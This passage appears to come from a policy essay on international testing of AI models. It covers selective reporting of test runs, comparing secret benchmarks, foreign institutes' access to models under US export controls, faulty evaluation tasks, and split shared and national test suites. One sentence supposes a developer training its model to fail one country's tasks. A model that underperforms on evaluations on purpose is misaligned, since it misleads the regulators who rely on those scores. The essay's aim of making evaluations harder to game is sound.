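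An agreement that lets a developer choose where to be tested also lets it pick the most favorable result. A model that solves each task 55% of the time has about a 21% chance of scoring below 20 in a single run. If five countries each run the test once and the developer can pick any result, the chance that at least one score is below 20 rises to about 70%. If the countries instead average the five results, the chance of falling below the threshold drops to about 7%. These figures assume independent tasks and runs, and suites of equal difficulty. An agreement should therefore require developers to disclose every official result.

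### Secret tests and access to American models

The United States can't easily give other governments the tasks in its classified benchmark, so they would have to accept its scores without checking the tasks. Canada's institute has argued for publishing a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous material, such as hacking or weapons datasets. That would help other governments judge a secret test, but not compare its scores with their own.

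To compare their secret suites, the countries could each run their own on the same ten downloadable models and publish only the scores. If a model that solves 20 American tasks usually solves about 15 British ones, each government could roughly convert the other's results, provided the two suites measure similar skills. But the United States would have to share the score itself. If it reported only that a model was "not covered", the EU wouldn't know whether the model had solved 15 tasks or 19, and couldn't apply a threshold of 16.

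Foreign institutes also need access to the models they test. Before the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic, the United States had applied export controls to chips for training AI models but never to a model itself, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The order covered all foreign nationals, so in principle a similar one could stop a company from sending a model to a foreign government's testers.

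Later that year the White House pressed to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute tested them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request that developers not share models with the institute before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Two days later, Conner still listed foreign access among the open questions about the unpublished US framework, although the companies may have had a clearer answer in private.

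British access seems safe for now, but it depends on a policy that changed within weeks. The EU has a legal right to demand access to a model, so a company could be in a worse position there if US export controls forbade it to comply. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and their institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis caused by AI. The American government could reply that every extra copy of an unreleased model gives someone another chance to steal it. Letting foreign testers work on computers in the United States would reduce that risk, but the host could then watch what they tested.

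### Why countries might keep their tests different

Singapore's low maths score was noticed only because two other institutes had run the same test. If the three governments had agreed that Singapore would test the model for all of them, they would all have adopted 89.9% as the official figure.

But repeating a test doesn't reveal a flaw in the test. In the third exercise, the instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed as a result. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't download, and both models failed it every time. Seah and colleagues found signs of technical faults like these in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Better models might have worked around the faults, but any institute that used the same tasks on the same machines would probably have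 underestimated these two models.

Separate tests are also harder to game, because a developer that trains its model to fail one country's tasks gains little in a country that uses different ones. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, similarly asks AI companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them disclose where their conclusions differ.

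Small countries can't afford to write their own test suites, and developers would have to prepare for several tests if each country used a different one. Governments could share half the tasks. Each country's testing institute would run 20 shared tasks and 20 of its own, running every task five times. If two institutes got very different scores on the shared tasks, they would look for a mistake in how one of them had run the test. If they agreed on those but differed on the others, they would check whether one set was harder, had broken tasks or had leaked. A country with too few testers to write tasks could run the shared half and accept other countries' data for the rest.
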